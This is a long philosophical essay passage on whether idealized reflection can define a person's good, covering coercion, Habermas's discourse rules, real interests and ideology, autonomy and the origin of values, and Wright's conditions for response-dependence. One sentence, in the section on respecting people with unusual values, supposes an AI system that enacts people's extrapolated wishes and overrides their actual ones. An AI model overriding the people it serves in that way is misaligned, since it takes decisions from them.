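The moral test also has awkward cases. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, describes a justly imprisoned man who gives up his plan to escape because the warden threatens to take away his entertainment privileges. Parents also make children eat their vegetables by threatening to withhold dessert. Neither the warden nor the parents violate anyone's rights, but it is natural to say they use coercion. Pugh concludes that a moral baseline is the wrong way to explain why a choice made under threat is not fully voluntary.

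### Reflection without threats

Suppose Owen Wingrave's grandfather says he will leave his fortune to somebody else unless Owen joins the army. If Owen had always expected to inherit, this is a threat by the descriptive standard. On Wertheimer's test, it is a threat only if Owen has a right to the money. If he has no right to it, his reflection could count as free of coercion even if he thought about little except the money.

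A moral test therefore requires a theory of rights first. This isn't quite a value baseline, because it concerns how other people may treat Owen, not whether he should value soldiering. But the difference matters less if Owen is trying to work out what sons owe their families, because a rule about what families may demand of their sons would already answer part of his question.

The designer of an idealization procedure may be able to avoid this dispute. Courts have to distinguish threats from hard bargains because they can't forbid all bargaining, but reflection doesn't require bargaining. A procedure could therefore ban everyone from attaching rewards or penalties to the conclusion a person reaches, much as Brandt's did, without deciding which proposals are threats. This would exclude some harmless offers, but Owen can reflect without them. A similar ban aimed at manipulation would do far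 more harm, because it would also exclude novels, teachers and friends, which people need in order to reflect.

Even this broad ban needs to distinguish threats from warnings. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Nozick's paper, discusses an employer who announces that his business will close if the workers elect a union. If he would rather stay open, and his only reason for committing to close is to frighten them, he is threatening them. If he would close anyway and just wants them to know, he is warning them. The disputed case is an employer who would close anyway but announces it to influence the vote. The cases differ in the employer's reasons, which are psychological facts even if they may be hard to discover.

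Another reason coercion may seem less of a danger to reflection than manipulation is that it can leave people's preferences unchanged. Pugh points out that a robbery victim still prefers keeping his wallet to handing it over, but the robber has removed the option of keeping it safely. Successful manipulation could instead make him want to give his wallet away. A procedure based on what people want might therefore be able to identify their preferences despite a threat.

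But lasting coercion can also change what people want. Gilabert, in *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique*, cites the social theorist Jon Elster's point that people in subordinate positions may lower their aspirations to avoid the frustration of wanting what they can't have. A slave who has never had a prospect of freedom might stop wishing for it, and banning threats during his reflection would not bring the wish back. Zimmerman's test also has this problem, because it relies on the slave's strong preference not to be a slave. If beatings have destroyed that preference, the owner's proposal to skip one no longer counts as coercive under the test.

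### Habermas's rules for discussion

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tried to deal with unequal power through rules for discussion. He wanted the only force in a discussion to be that of the better argument. In an essay on discourse ethics from the 1980s, he adapted a set of rules from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

- Everyone who is able to speak and act may take part.
- Anyone may question any claim, introduce any claim, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
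- No coercion, internal or external, may prevent anyone from using these rights.

Habermas connects the validity of norms with such discussion. In *Boston Review*, the legal scholar Frank Michelman quotes Habermas's principle that the only valid norms are those that everyone affected could agree to "as participants in rational discourses". A companion principle requires that everyone could freely accept how general obedience to the norm would affect each person's interests.

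One objection is that equality and openness are already values. A defender of a caste system may think that some people's opinions should count for less. A religious order may expect novices to listen for years before they question anything. Habermas's rules rule out both views before anybody has discussed them.

Michelman finds a more specific circularity. People disagree about whether a ban on racist speech helps citizens to debate as equals or stops them from debating freely. According to Habermas, only a properly democratic debate can settle this question legitimately. But we can't tell whether the debate was properly democratic until we know whether it should have allowed racist speech. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin raises a similar problem and prefers to start with the substantive principle that government should treat everyone with equal concern and respect.

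Habermas admits the circularity. He describes citizens as creating their own authority to make law in a "performatively self-referential manner", and relies on two kinds of discussion that influence each other. Informal debate in society puts pressure on parliaments and courts, whose laws in turn protect informal debate. Such a system might gradually improve even if it started badly, but it could also entrench its starting point. A country that begins by banning racist speech and one that begins by allowing it might both hold lively debates that confirm the rule they already have.

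### Does arguing commit people to the rules?

Habermas's main reply is that people who argue seriously have already accepted equality and openness, so he hasn't imposed them on anyone. Kauppinen (2002), in *Reason, Recognition, and Internal Critique*, classes this as criticism based on norms implicit in people's own practices. In Habermas's case, these norms are the "unavoidable idealizing presuppositions" of speech. For example, someone who makes a claim submits it to an authority higher than any actual ruler or majority.

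Habermas supports this with sentences that seem to undermine themselves. It is odd to say "I finally convinced him by lying to him", because we would normally call that tricking him or talking him into something. It would be just as odd for a committee to say it had convinced itself that a rule was fair by silencing everyone who objected. If he is right, participants already accept the prior standard when they enter a discussion, and a theorist only has to point it out.

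These examples show that certain methods are inconsistent with a claim to have convinced somebody. It is less clear that they establish an equal right to speak. A council of priests could argue sincerely with one another without consulting the laity. Kauppinen raises a similar problem for a related theory by the philosopher Axel Honneth, asking why a group should, by its own standards, extend equal recognition to all its members, or to outsiders. Habermas could reply that the priests claim their conclusions are valid for everybody, so they owe everybody an answer. But the priests might believe they can anticipate and answer the laity's objections without including them in the discussion.

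People can also refuse to argue. Owen's family might say that honour is something a man feels, and that anyone who asks for an argument has missed the point. Habermas would doubt that they could live like this for long, since people constantly make claims and ask for reasons in everyday life. He may be right, but a family that argues about everyday matters, such as the price of coal, hasn't obviously agreed to debate honour as well.

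If we accepted the rules anyway, they would exclude threats and silencing, and the requirement of sincerity would exclude lies. But they would allow the sincere cult recruiter, provided he let the students sleep, answered all their questions and invited their parents to join in. They would also allow the egoist novel. The altruist could discuss it with dozens of honest friends who put no pressure on her and still become an egoist. Her friends could not learn from analysing the word "convince" whether the book had convinced her or misled her.

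The ban on *internal* coercion helps only if we know which of a person's own motives count as coercion. The recruiter's students may be afraid to doubt him, and this fear may coerce them from inside. But a monk who is reluctant to question his abbot may be afraid, or he may be showing humility, which he regards as a condition of learning anything. Arguing seriously doesn't commit him to either description.

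We could also ask what the participants would accept if they were better informed and more reasonable. Besch (2018) explains in *On Justification, Idealization, and Discursive Purchase* that the more we idealize people, the less say the actual people have. Suppose Betty has coherent reasons for rejecting a proposal. An undemanding test counts her rejection against the proposal, but a demanding one does so only if Better Betty, her ideally reasonable twin, would reject it too. Besch thinks the standard should be low enough for actual people to meet. That protects Betty from theorists who claim to speak for Better Betty, but it also gives weight to any opinions she holds because someone has manipulated her.

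### What people would want without power over them

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes argued that some of the most effective uses of power cause no open conflict. Political scientists had studied how powerful people win open disputes and keep issues off the agenda. Lukes added that powerful people can also shape what others want, so that nobody has a complaint. He contrasted these wants with people's *real interests*, roughly what they would want if they could choose with relative autonomy, and in particular independently of that power.

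One of Lukes's examples is Gary, Indiana, a town dominated by U.S. Steel. Gary took much longer than neighbouring East Chicago to act against air pollution, and the company's reputation seems to have helped keep the issue from coming up. Lukes thought it safe to assume that people would rather not be poisoned, other things being equal. Few of us would disagree, but this is still a modest assumption about what is good for people, and it doesn't depend on imagining Gary without U.S. Steel.

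Less obvious interests are harder to identify in this way. A woman who grew up in a strictly patriarchal village may want to devote her life to her husband's family. To find out what she would want if men had never had power over her, we would have to imagine a different village, with different schools, marriages and perhaps a different religion. We could imagine many such villages, and she might want different things in each. In the 2005 edition of his book, Lukes doubted that there is one definitive set of real interests. He thought that what counts as a real interest depends partly on the investigator's purposes and methods, which also need a justification.

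Raymond Geuss made the idea more precise in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981). Critical theory is a tradition of social criticism associated with the Frankfurt School, a group of German thinkers influenced by Marx. Among other things, it criticizes *ideology*, meaning widespread, mistaken attitudes that make a bad social order seem acceptable. Gilabert's examples from working life include the beliefs that workers and employers bargain as equals, that personal worth depends on winning competitions, and that happiness depends mostly on a positive attitude.

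Geuss describes two tests for people's real interests. On the perfect knowledge test, these are the interests they would form if they knew all the empirical facts about their situation and what would satisfy them. On the optimal conditions test, they are the interests people would form in conditions of freedom, which means without deprivation or coercion and with correct information. Geuss recognizes that someone with perfect knowledge might still form monstrous interests, but he thinks this objection brings too much morality into the criticism of ideology.

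The same circularity arises when we ask which conditions count as free. Deciding what counts as coercion reopens the dispute about baselines. Deciding what counts as deprivation requires a list of what people need, which is already a partial list of their real interests. Everyone would include food, but it is less clear whether someone who lacks leisure, privacy or influence at work is deprived.

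Requiring correct information doesn't assume what people should value when the information concerns profits and wages. But an ideology can also include values, such as the belief that personal worth depends on winning. If correct information includes the truth about personal worth, we must know that truth before applying the test. If it doesn't, people can enter otherwise optimal conditions still believing that their worth depends on winning.

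Geuss also discusses the principle that people must be the final judges of whether they are free. This principle stops critics from declaring everyone who disagrees with them a victim of ideology. However, the people whose desires have been most thoroughly shaped by power may be the most certain that they are free. Counting only the judgments people make in free conditions would require someone to identify those conditions first.

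### Gilabert's objective account

Gilabert thinks that Geuss's tests can provide evidence of people's real interests but can't explain what makes those interests real. He argues that the idea of real interests works best with an objective account of well-being, on which some things are good for people whether or not they want them. On this account, an interest is merely apparent if its object isn't good for the person who has it. His list of goods for workers includes self-determination, personal development, supportive cooperation, knowledge and a positive sense of themselves. Someone who does monotonous work for a domineering boss may lack several of these, even if she is content.

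Gilabert's main argument is about how people explain a change of mind. Suppose a worker who used to care only about outdoing her colleagues comes to value working with them. She may say that cooperation was better for her all along. He thinks subjective theories can't make sense of this, because on those theories cooperation could not have been good for her before she wanted it.

That is a serious objection to the view that what is good for people is getting what they currently want, but it has less force against theories that use idealized wants. The person in Sobel's pineapple example can say, after her first taste, that pineapple would have been good for her years ago. The worker can likewise say that she would have wanted to cooperate under better conditions, and that this was already true when she cared only about winning.

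But that reply requires saying what the better conditions are, which Lukes and Geuss had difficulty doing. Gilabert can say what real interests are without defining those conditions. He avoids the circularity by openly assuming a baseline of values. Defenders of the constitutive reading can't do this, but a critic of working conditions may be willing to.

Gilabert still needs a way to test whether his list is right. He recommends reflective equilibrium, in a form that leaves every starting judgment open to revision and draws on the experience of people of different classes, genders and races. Ideally, everyone affected would agree in the end. He treats their agreement only as evidence that the list is right, so a discussion can be useful even if we aren't sure it was perfectly free.

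The usual worry about objective accounts is that they encourage paternalism. A government that thought it knew people's real interests might try to force those interests on them. Gilabert replies that self-determination is itself one of these interests, and that respect for people limits what anyone may do for their benefit. He also distinguishes whether a critic's claims are true from whether the critic addresses people considerately. In his view, objectivism should make critics more humble, since sincerely wanting something does not guarantee that it is good. This seems right, but it depends on critics remembering that their list of interests could be wrong.

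### Equal voices and shared mistakes

Suppose the workers, managers and owners of a factory meet to set wages. Everyone gets the same time to speak, the votes are secret, and nobody can lose their job for what they say. An observer could check most of these conditions with a stopwatch and the employment contracts, without knowing what the wages should be.

Suppose everyone at the meeting believes that people who do badly in life are mainly to blame for it. This is one of Gilabert's examples of ideology, and psychologists call the underlying mistake the fundamental attribution error. The lowest-paid workers vote for a pay scale that keeps them poor. Nobody has silenced or threatened them, and since the owners believe the same thing, nobody has lied to them either. The group's agreement is no evidence that the belief is true, because everyone already held it when they came in.

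The rules entitle anyone to question the belief, but that helps little if nobody thinks to question it. Outsiders might, unless they share the belief. Gilabert, drawing on Marx, also suggests that some social illusions resemble optical ones. People may remain prone to them, even after learning the truth, until the circumstances that produce them change. If so, the workers might need some experience of running a factory before an equal discussion helped them much.

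Social scientists could correct this belief because it is largely about what causes people to do badly, and the norm of accuracy is enough to justify calling it a distortion. The belief that personal worth depends on winning is harder to call a distortion. A critic could point out that competitions need losers, so a society that bases self-esteem on winning can't provide it for everyone. This criticism starts from the workers' own outlook and doesn't require them to accept new values. But the workers could respond by looking for another source of self-esteem, or by concluding that most people don't deserve much of it. To say that the second response is still a product of the ideology, the critic needs a view about what people are worth.

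## Autonomy and the origin of a person's first values

The workers at the factory meeting probably learned from other people, as children, that a person's worth depends on winning. Everyone gets their first values this way. Philosophers who write about *autonomy*, or self-rule, try to say when such values are still a person's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, an autonomous person acts on desires and considerations that are "not simply imposed externally" on her. This requirement resembles a non-manipulation condition that covers a whole life. If someone could state it without a prior standard, a theorist of idealized reflection could use it too.

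### Identification and procedural independence

Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin) developed one of the most influential accounts of autonomy, in papers from 1976 onwards and a book in 1988. He starts from the fact that people have attitudes towards their own desires. For example, a smoker can want a cigarette and wish she didn't. *The Concept of Autonomy* (Dworkin 1981) therefore links autonomy to *identification*, in which a person reflects on her motives and accepts them as part of herself. She needn't have chosen those motives, because she can judge them afterwards.

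Identification isn't enough for autonomy, as Vice (1999) shows in *Personal Autonomy* with the example of a wife who sincerely wants to devote her life to her husband's comfort. She identifies with this desire, but only because she has never realized that she could live differently. Dworkin's second condition, *procedural independence*, is meant to deal with such cases by requiring that nothing has influenced the person's identification in ways that make it "in some way alien" to her.

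In his 1988 book, Dworkin weakened the first condition. He required only that a person have the capacity to ask whether she identifies with her motives, because he thought that manipulation attacks this capacity rather than particular identifications. Vice replies that an unused capacity gives a person no control over her life. Both versions rely mainly on procedural independence to exclude manipulation, and Dworkin acknowledged that this is hard to define. It requires a principled way to distinguish influences that "subvert" people's reflective and critical faculties from those that "promote and improve them". In trying to define autonomy, he arrived at something very like premise 3 of the five-step argument. His terms are evaluative, but they evaluate a person's reasoning rather than the values it leads to.

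### Learning where a value came from

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, John Christman tries to avoid an outside standard by relying on the person's own reaction. The test is whether she would feel deeply alienated from a value if she reflected on it in light of how it developed. Alienation is stronger than regret, because she would feel the value constricting her like an external force and want to get rid of it. Christman imagines a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, which she had forgotten. If this discovery would make her disavow her devotion, her autonomy is in doubt. But a man who thinks his parents were too strict passes the test if he still accepts the way he turned out.

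The difficulty is that people judge their past by the values they have now. If the kidnappers' manipulation was thorough, the revolutionary might be grateful to them and say that nobody sees what the regime is really like without some pain.

Christman therefore adds that nothing may distort the reflection itself, in particular by guaranteeing its result. His examples of distorting factors are drugs that prevent concentration, torture, intimidation, and an education that severely limits people's chances to raise questions and reach "minimally independent conclusions". A purely descriptive test of whether something guarantees the result could exclude too much. A mother's love for her baby may guarantee that she won't repudiate that love, however much she learns about hormones, and few of us would say that it distorts her reflection. To exclude torture but allow the love, we need a view about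 which guaranteed results are compatible with reflecting well, and that is at least a reasoning standard. Christman admits that the clause needs refining, because everybody's reflection is systematically distorted to some extent.

### Bypassing a person's capacities

Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers to argue that a person's actual history matters. One works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else, and she came to value it in an ordinary way. Her colleague had different priorities until brainwashers gave her the same values. A test that considers only their present states of mind can't distinguish the two women. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, thinks Christman's test has trouble with such pairs too, because the brainwashed woman's present mind determines how she would react to learning that she was brainwashed. She might well say that she had been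 wasting her life before.

On Mele's account, as Weimer sets it out, a person does not possess a value autonomously if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and is "practically unable" to shed it as a result. Those capacities include her ability to assess and revise her values rationally. She is practically unable to shed a value if she can't bring about the conditions in which she could give it up and they won't come about by themselves. Mele makes exceptions for people who arranged the bypassing themselves, such as a smoker who hires a hypnotist, and for values that a person's other attitudes would support.

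This test depends very little on a prior standard. We can tell that the brainwashers bypassed the colleague's reasoning without deciding how much philosophy matters, or even whether she used to reason well. The test also correctly excludes the influence of the surgeon who made Lonnie-Plus devoted to him. But it doesn't exclude influences that work through a person's capacities, such as the egoist novel that the altruist reads, thinks over and discusses with her sister.

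Even an acceptable history isn't always enough to make a value autonomous. In another of Mele's cases, Alice, an addiction specialist, deliberately makes herself dependent on heroin to study the experience. When she decides that the experiment is too dangerous, she can't stop wanting the drug. Nobody bypassed her capacities, but she no longer controls the desire. Weimer adds a second addict, who could stop if she decided to but is too preoccupied with her next dose to think sensibly about whether to stop. He concludes that a person must remain able to recognize when a value needs reconsidering and to act on that judgment.

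Someone then has to decide which evidence calls for reconsideration. Weimer imagines Martin Luther learning, the night before he defends his reforms, that a rebellious translator forged the Bible passages they depend on. If Luther couldn't take this in, he would not be in control of his values, and we can judge that using only a standard of factual accuracy. If a friend instead told him that his doctrine made people miserable, whether he ought to reconsider would depend partly on how much misery matters in religion.

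Other philosophers think the history of a person's values is irrelevant, at least to blame. In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) discusses a woman whom manipulators turn into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If she then injures someone out of malice, Talbert thinks it reasonable to blame her, because blame is a response to ill will and her ill will is real. He may be right, but we can blame her for acting on her new values without supposing that they show what is good for her. Her history could therefore matter to a theory of idealized reflection even if it is irrelevant to blame.

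### Back to childhood

Mele's hard-working philosopher is meant to be the clear case of someone with values of her own. Suppose she thought carefully about her career at twenty, using intellectual habits she had picked up at ten from teachers her parents had taught her to trust at five. If her reflection at twenty must be uncorrupted to establish that her love of philosophy is her own, we have to check the earlier influences too. Eventually we reach an age when she had no values or standards for assessing anything.

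Harry Frankfurt's work on free will, which inspired Dworkin's account, faces a similar regress within a single moment. If a desire is someone's own because she has a higher-order desire to act on it, we can ask what makes the higher-order desire her own. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes structural from procedural replies. Frankfurt gives a structural reply, that a decisive commitment settles the question at every level at once. This might stop the regress, but the brainwashed philosopher could be as decisive as her colleague. Procedural replies such as Christman's and Mele's add conditions on how the person came to reflect as she does, which raises the question of how she acquired her first values in childhood.

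Early childhood doesn't provide a starting point free of adult influence. In a lecture on authenticity, Giesinger explains that small children seem unable to examine what adults teach them because they lack the intellectual capacities, factual knowledge and standards to do so, and depend on those adults for everything. The philosopher of education Richard Peters wrote that children have to "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". It is also unclear how to apply Mele's test to a toddler. Since she has hardly any capacities for control over her mental life, one could say that the most ruthless indoctrination bypasses nothing, or that ordinary parenting bypasses the few capacities she has.

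Children acquire the habit of critical thinking from other people as well, so it may not later filter out the values that shouldn't be there. Abdullayeva (2020), in *Educating for Autonomy*, cites John Stuart Mill, whose father and Jeremy Bentham trained him in rigorous analysis from an early age. As a young man he became depressed and felt that his habit of analysis was not really his own.

A regress is harmless if it ends. Garnett (2014), in *The Autonomous Life*, defines autonomy as resistance to subjection to other people's wills. Roughly, someone who deliberately changes a woman's preferences subjects her to his will unless she would endorse his intention on learning of it. Her endorsement doesn't count if it results from an earlier subjection. Garnett points out that this definition is recursive rather than circular, since nobody has had infinitely many influences and the chain must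 stop at one that was unintentional or unendorsed.

That answers the charge of circularity, but the chain tends to stop at a person's parents. Garnett accepts that everyone is to some degree subject to the wills of their parents and educators. If so, nearly every adult's endorsements come partly from an earlier subjection. He can accept this because he treats autonomy as having enough resistance to others, which doesn't require complete independence. A theorist who wants to know whether a particular endorsement shows what someone should value would still have to decide how much parental influence is too much.

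### Noggle on self-creation

Robert Noggle thinks the regress depends on a mistaken assumption. In *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005), he rejects what he calls the *ab initio* requirement, that a value can be authentic only if it derives from another authentic value. A person could meet this requirement only by creating her own first values. As Abdullayeva reports his argument, her self would then have to exist before it was created. Since this is impossible, Noggle concludes that authenticity can't require it.

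In his view, an authentic self gradually forms out of something that isn't yet a self. A child acquires a fairly stable set of core attitudes and some ability to reflect on them. These attitudes rarely change later, and when they do, it is usually to resolve a tension among them, as when a believer gives up her faith because of the amount of suffering in the world. The new self is authentic if it develops from the old one "according to its own internal logic". Mill, for example, returned to utilitarianism after his depression because he had found a basis for it in his own experience. A brain injury or a malicious surgeon would break this continuity.

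Noggle applies this even to dreadful upbringings. Edgar is the son of a crime boss who encourages his violent impulses and discourages his sympathy for others. Olivia grows up in a patriarchal society, believes that women are naturally subservient, and wants above all to be a housewife. Their parents use the same techniques as other parents. Noggle thinks we can be outraged at how the parents stunted Edgar and Olivia, but not on the ground that they imprisoned a better self, because there was no other self. Bringing up a child creates a first self rather than destroying an existing one, as brainwashing an adult does.

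This explains why the same methods seem worse when someone uses them on Mele's philosopher than on a three-year-old. It also doesn't assume what people should value, since being bad doesn't make Edgar's violence any less his own. However, many children fall between the two cases. If an armed group abducts an eight-year-old boy and trains him to kill, he already has some values, but few are settled, and it is unclear whether the group destroys his self or finishes forming it.

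Abdullayeva objects that if Olivia can't resist her desire to be submissive, she has no real alternative to a submissive life, and it is odd to call that life autonomous. She prefers to say that a person's first values are neither authentic nor inauthentic until the person can form a view of them. Noggle could reply that most people are equally unable to stop loving their children.

The idea of an internal logic also leaves some cases open. The egoist novel might have exposed a real tension in the altruist's values or merely persuaded her that there was one, and we need a standard of good reasoning to tell which. Some good changes also don't follow from what a person already values. Callard (2018) presents this as a dilemma in *The Problem of Self-Creation*. If my new values follow from my old ones, I am only working out who I already was, and if they don't, the change isn't my own doing.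 She answers that a person's efforts can get their point from the values she is trying to acquire. This account fits a music student who works at hearing what her teacher hears, but it fits a cult recruit who works hard to become as devoted as the older members equally well.

### What the child will need later

Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers also look forwards. They deny that any of a child's values is authentic in its own right, and judge a child's upbringing by its effects on the adult. Abdullayeva quotes the version that Cuypers published in 2009. A child's first set of beliefs and values is authentic, for the purposes of responsibility, if it meets three conditions:

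- It includes everything needed for the child to grow into someone who is morally responsible for what she does.
- It includes nothing that would subvert this responsibility.
- The child acquired it by means that would not subvert it either.

This gives a way to distinguish education from indoctrination when the methods look alike. A father who makes his five-year-old say sorry before she understands why is relying on habit, as is a cult that makes a child recite that doubt is a sickness. The habit of apologizing will probably help a child take responsibility for hurting people, whereas the cult's habit may leave her unable to question an order to hurt them. Even a good aim can be subversive on this account. In Abdullayeva's example, a boy grows up with such an overpowering desire to be morally perfect that he never considers whether anything else matters.

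The solution avoids the regress by giving up the search for a pure origin, but it depends heavily on a prior standard. Cuypers holds that people are responsible for an act only if they know that it is right or wrong. Abdullayeva objects that a proper upbringing would then have to include moral knowledge, although an autonomous person might care more about art or money than about morality. We can use the account to condemn Edgar's upbringing because his father never taught him that violence is wrong, and few of us would mind assuming that it is. But if Edgar's parents had taught him that eating meat is wrong, or that it isn't, we would have to decide whether it is wrong before we could say whether they had given him moral knowledge.

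Abdullayeva's alternative is the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future. Parents may take their daughter to church, but they may not close off the "key options" she will want to choose from as an adult. This requires fewer assumptions about morality, though someone still has to decide which options are key. Practising the violin for four hours a day from the age of five makes a career in gymnastics unlikely, but few people would say it violates a child's rights. They would worry more if the child never learned to read, presumably because reading matters more in most lives than gymnastics does. That judgment is itself a modest value baseline.

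### Values that no history could redeem

All these accounts judge Olivia's desire by how she came to have it or what she can do about it. Some philosophers think this overlooks what is wrong with the desire itself. Paul Benson and Natalie Stoljar argue that autonomy requires *substantive* as well as procedural independence, so at least some attitudes or ways of life are incompatible with autonomy, however a person arrived at them.

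Stoljar discusses women who took risks with contraception, partly because they had learned that respectable women don't plan to have sex. Some had weighed the costs and benefits carefully and could have passed most procedural tests of autonomy, but Stoljar argues that they reasoned from an oppressive norm. Benson puts more weight on self-worth. In one of his cases, a respected doctor sincerely convinces his wife that she is mentally ill, and she stops trusting her own judgment. Benson's requirement that people regard themselves as competent to decide is narrow, since it leaves open what they should decide.

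Vice reaches a substantive view through a novel, Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*. She argues that its narrator, the butler Stevens, meets both of Dworkin's conditions and still fails to govern his own life. He identifies completely with his role and often reflects on what makes a great butler, but his ideal of dignity discourages him from questioning his employer or admitting his own feelings. This suggests a more limited objection, that Stevens's ideal stops him from thinking clearly, which doesn't require claiming that anything is wrong with being a butler. A reasoning standard would be enough to support that objection, but not to criticize someone who had thought clearly about service and still wanted to live like Stevens.

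*Adaptive preferences*, such as the lowered aspirations Elster described, are preferences people have because their options are limited. They are a common reason for wanting a test of what people value. In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, the members of a community can choose whatever they like, because they have been trained since childhood to want only what they can have. If getting what they want is enough for a good life, their lives are going very well. The same would be true of a girl whose village has no school for girls and who has learned not to want schooling.

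We cannot identify such preferences just by asking whether the person would want more if more were available. That descriptive test would also count against a man who loses the use of his legs, gives up football and comes to love chess. Most people would admire him for adapting, and would not discount his love of chess because he would rather have gone on playing football. The girl's case seems different because she should have been able to go to school. This is a clear case of the kind premise 2 requires, in which a descriptive test gives the wrong answer. Correcting it takes a standard of what people are entitled to, or of what is good for them, and neither is a standard of reasoning.

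### Respect for people with unusual values

The main reply to Benson and Stoljar is that a test of content is disrespectful. Consider a woman with a career and friends who, after years of thought, joins an enclosed convent where she must obey her superiors in everything. If a life with so little choice can't be autonomous, her careful decision counts for less than someone else's impulsive decision to buy a motorbike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that, on such a view, only people whose ways of life are acceptable from some political or theoretical standpoint would be autonomous. People with unusual values would then lose the protection that autonomy usually gives against paternalism.

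Dworkin adds that if autonomy ruled out letting others direct one's life, it would conflict with loyalty, commitment and love. He thinks an autonomous person can be "a tyrant or a slave, a saint or sinner", although he expects that people who often reflect on their values will tend to be suspicious of authority. Feminists have also disagreed about the ideal of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that early feminist writers distrusted it because it seemed to glorify a masculine self-sufficiency. A test that treated devotion to one's family as a sign of oppression would make the mistake they objected to.

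This reply is convincing when the issue is who may interfere with whom. The encyclopedia distinguishes *basic* autonomy, the status that entitles most adults to make their own decisions, from *ideal* autonomy, which perhaps nobody fully achieves. We could respect the basic autonomy of both the nun and Olivia and still doubt that Olivia's desires are a good guide to what she should value. Idealized reflection is about what she should value, so discounting her desires there doesn't by itself take any decision away from her. It would if someone acted on the result. An AI system that carried out people's extrapolated wishes, as Yudkowsky proposed, could override Olivia's actual wishes in favor of wishes she has never had.

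The reply also relies on a value, respect for persons, which Dworkin uses to defend neutrality about the content of people's lives. A defender of Olivia's patriarchal society might reject this value. But it concerns how we treat people who disagree with us and leaves open what Olivia should want, so the reply assumes less than Benson and Stoljar do.

### Reflecting with inherited values

An idealization procedure has to start with a person, but if we imagine Olivia without the influences on her, there is no single obvious person to consult. The same is true of Owen Wingrave and the woman from the patriarchal village.

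We could follow Noggle and start with whatever values people have. On the constitutive reading, this gives parents and governments the strange power to determine what is good for children. If a regime taught children from birth to love obedience, and no amount of reflection would change their minds, obedience would really be good for them, as running the surgeon's errands would be for Lonnie. On the evidential reading, we can say that the regime has made its citizens' reflection a worse guide to their good, but we then need an independent reason to think that obedience isn't as good as they believe.

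A more promising approach is to let a person keep all her inherited values and require only that she be able to question any of them. She can do this gradually, as Christman suggests, using the values she isn't questioning to examine the one she is. Weimer's condition that people can recognize and act on reasons to reconsider would serve the same purpose. The approach needs a standard of reasoning, but not an uninfluenced starting point or a list of acceptable values. It would count against Olivia's upbringing if she had been left unable even to consider another life, and in her favour if she had considered several and still preferred her own.

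It would not rule out Edgar's case if he can question everything. He could learn exactly what his victims feel, wonder whether he ought to care, and still find that he has no objection to hurting them, because his father made sure he would have none. We could say that this upbringing disqualifies his reflection, but his father's methods were ordinary, and they differed from other parents' use of praise and example mainly in making him cruel.

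## Whether ideal conditions can be specified without assuming the answer

Edgar, the crime boss's son, can question everything he believes and still see no objection to hurting people. Anyone who wants to discount his conclusion may want to require that the person reflecting already be decent. Crispin Wright developed a test for when a requirement like this spoils an explanation, in a 1988 paper on moral values and in his book *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). His main example was colour.

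### Wright's four conditions

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* introduces the test through Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. Socrates thinks the gods love these acts because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro therefore reads the gods' love as constitutive, and Socrates reads it as evidential. Looking at more acts won't settle the disagreement, because both men expect the gods to love exactly the pious ones.

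Wright states this kind of agreement in what he calls a provisional equation:

If conditions C obtain, then (x is F if and only if S judges that x is F).

For colour, F might be "red", S an observer, and C the conditions for judging colour well. Wright puts the conditions at the front because of a problem Mark Johnston raised. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in the dark. If "red" meant "what someone would judge to be red in good light", the chameleon would not be red, because it would turn green when we switched on the lamp. Wright's equation avoids this mistake because it applies only once the lamp is on.

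Reflection can change people much as the lamp changes the chameleon, but a theorist of idealized reflection can't easily copy Wright's solution. An equation that applied only after idealization would cover Lonnie-Plus but not the actual Lonnie, who needs to know what is good for him while he is still ill and misinformed.

A provisional equation can be true on either reading. Wright thinks we may conclude that the judgments *determine* the facts if it meets four conditions:

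- *A priority*: people can know the equation is true just by understanding the concept.
- *Substantiality*: C describes definite conditions, and doesn't amount to "whatever it takes to judge correctly".
- *Independence*: C doesn't presuppose which things are F.
- *Extremal condition*: no better explanation is available of why the equation meets the other three.

Pain is an example of why he needs the last one. People who judge that they are in pain are generally right, but only because pain is hard to miss, not because their judgment puts them in pain.

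### Colour and Jones's remark

Wright's conditions for judging colour require the object to be in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in the light found outdoors and out of shadow "at noon on a cloudy summer's day". The observer must have normal eyesight, pay attention, understand the colour word, and have no doubt that these conditions are met. The conditions satisfy independence because we could check them, for example by testing the observer's eyesight and looking at the weather, before anyone had said what colour the object was. They also satisfy substantiality because they describe a particular kind of light instead of just "the light that shows things as they are".

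Wright specifies *normal* conditions because he thinks "ideal" conditions for seeing colour would be just those in which people get colours right, which would make the equation trivial. Theories of value nearly always appeal to ideal conditions, so they risk the same triviality.

A description of ideal conditions can easily presuppose the fact being judged. To judge whether a sculpture is pear-shaped, we have to walk round it, and it must keep its shape while we do. But that requirement assumes it already has a shape. Wright suggests avoiding this by posting several observers around it at once. We could still use measurements to correct their judgments, so he concludes that those judgments track its shape rather than determine it.

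Wright's moral example is the judgment that a remark of Jones's was "culpably insensitive". Suppose Jones told a newly widowed colleague that at least she would have more room in the wardrobe. In Wright's account, a good judge would consider Jones's motives and what he could have foreseen, make no mistakes about logic or non-moral facts, take in everything morally relevant, and give the matter full attention. A man who thinks that grieving people need toughening up might do most of this and see nothing wrong with the remark. To exclude such judges, Wright also requires the judge to be morally suitable, which means having the right principles or sentiments.

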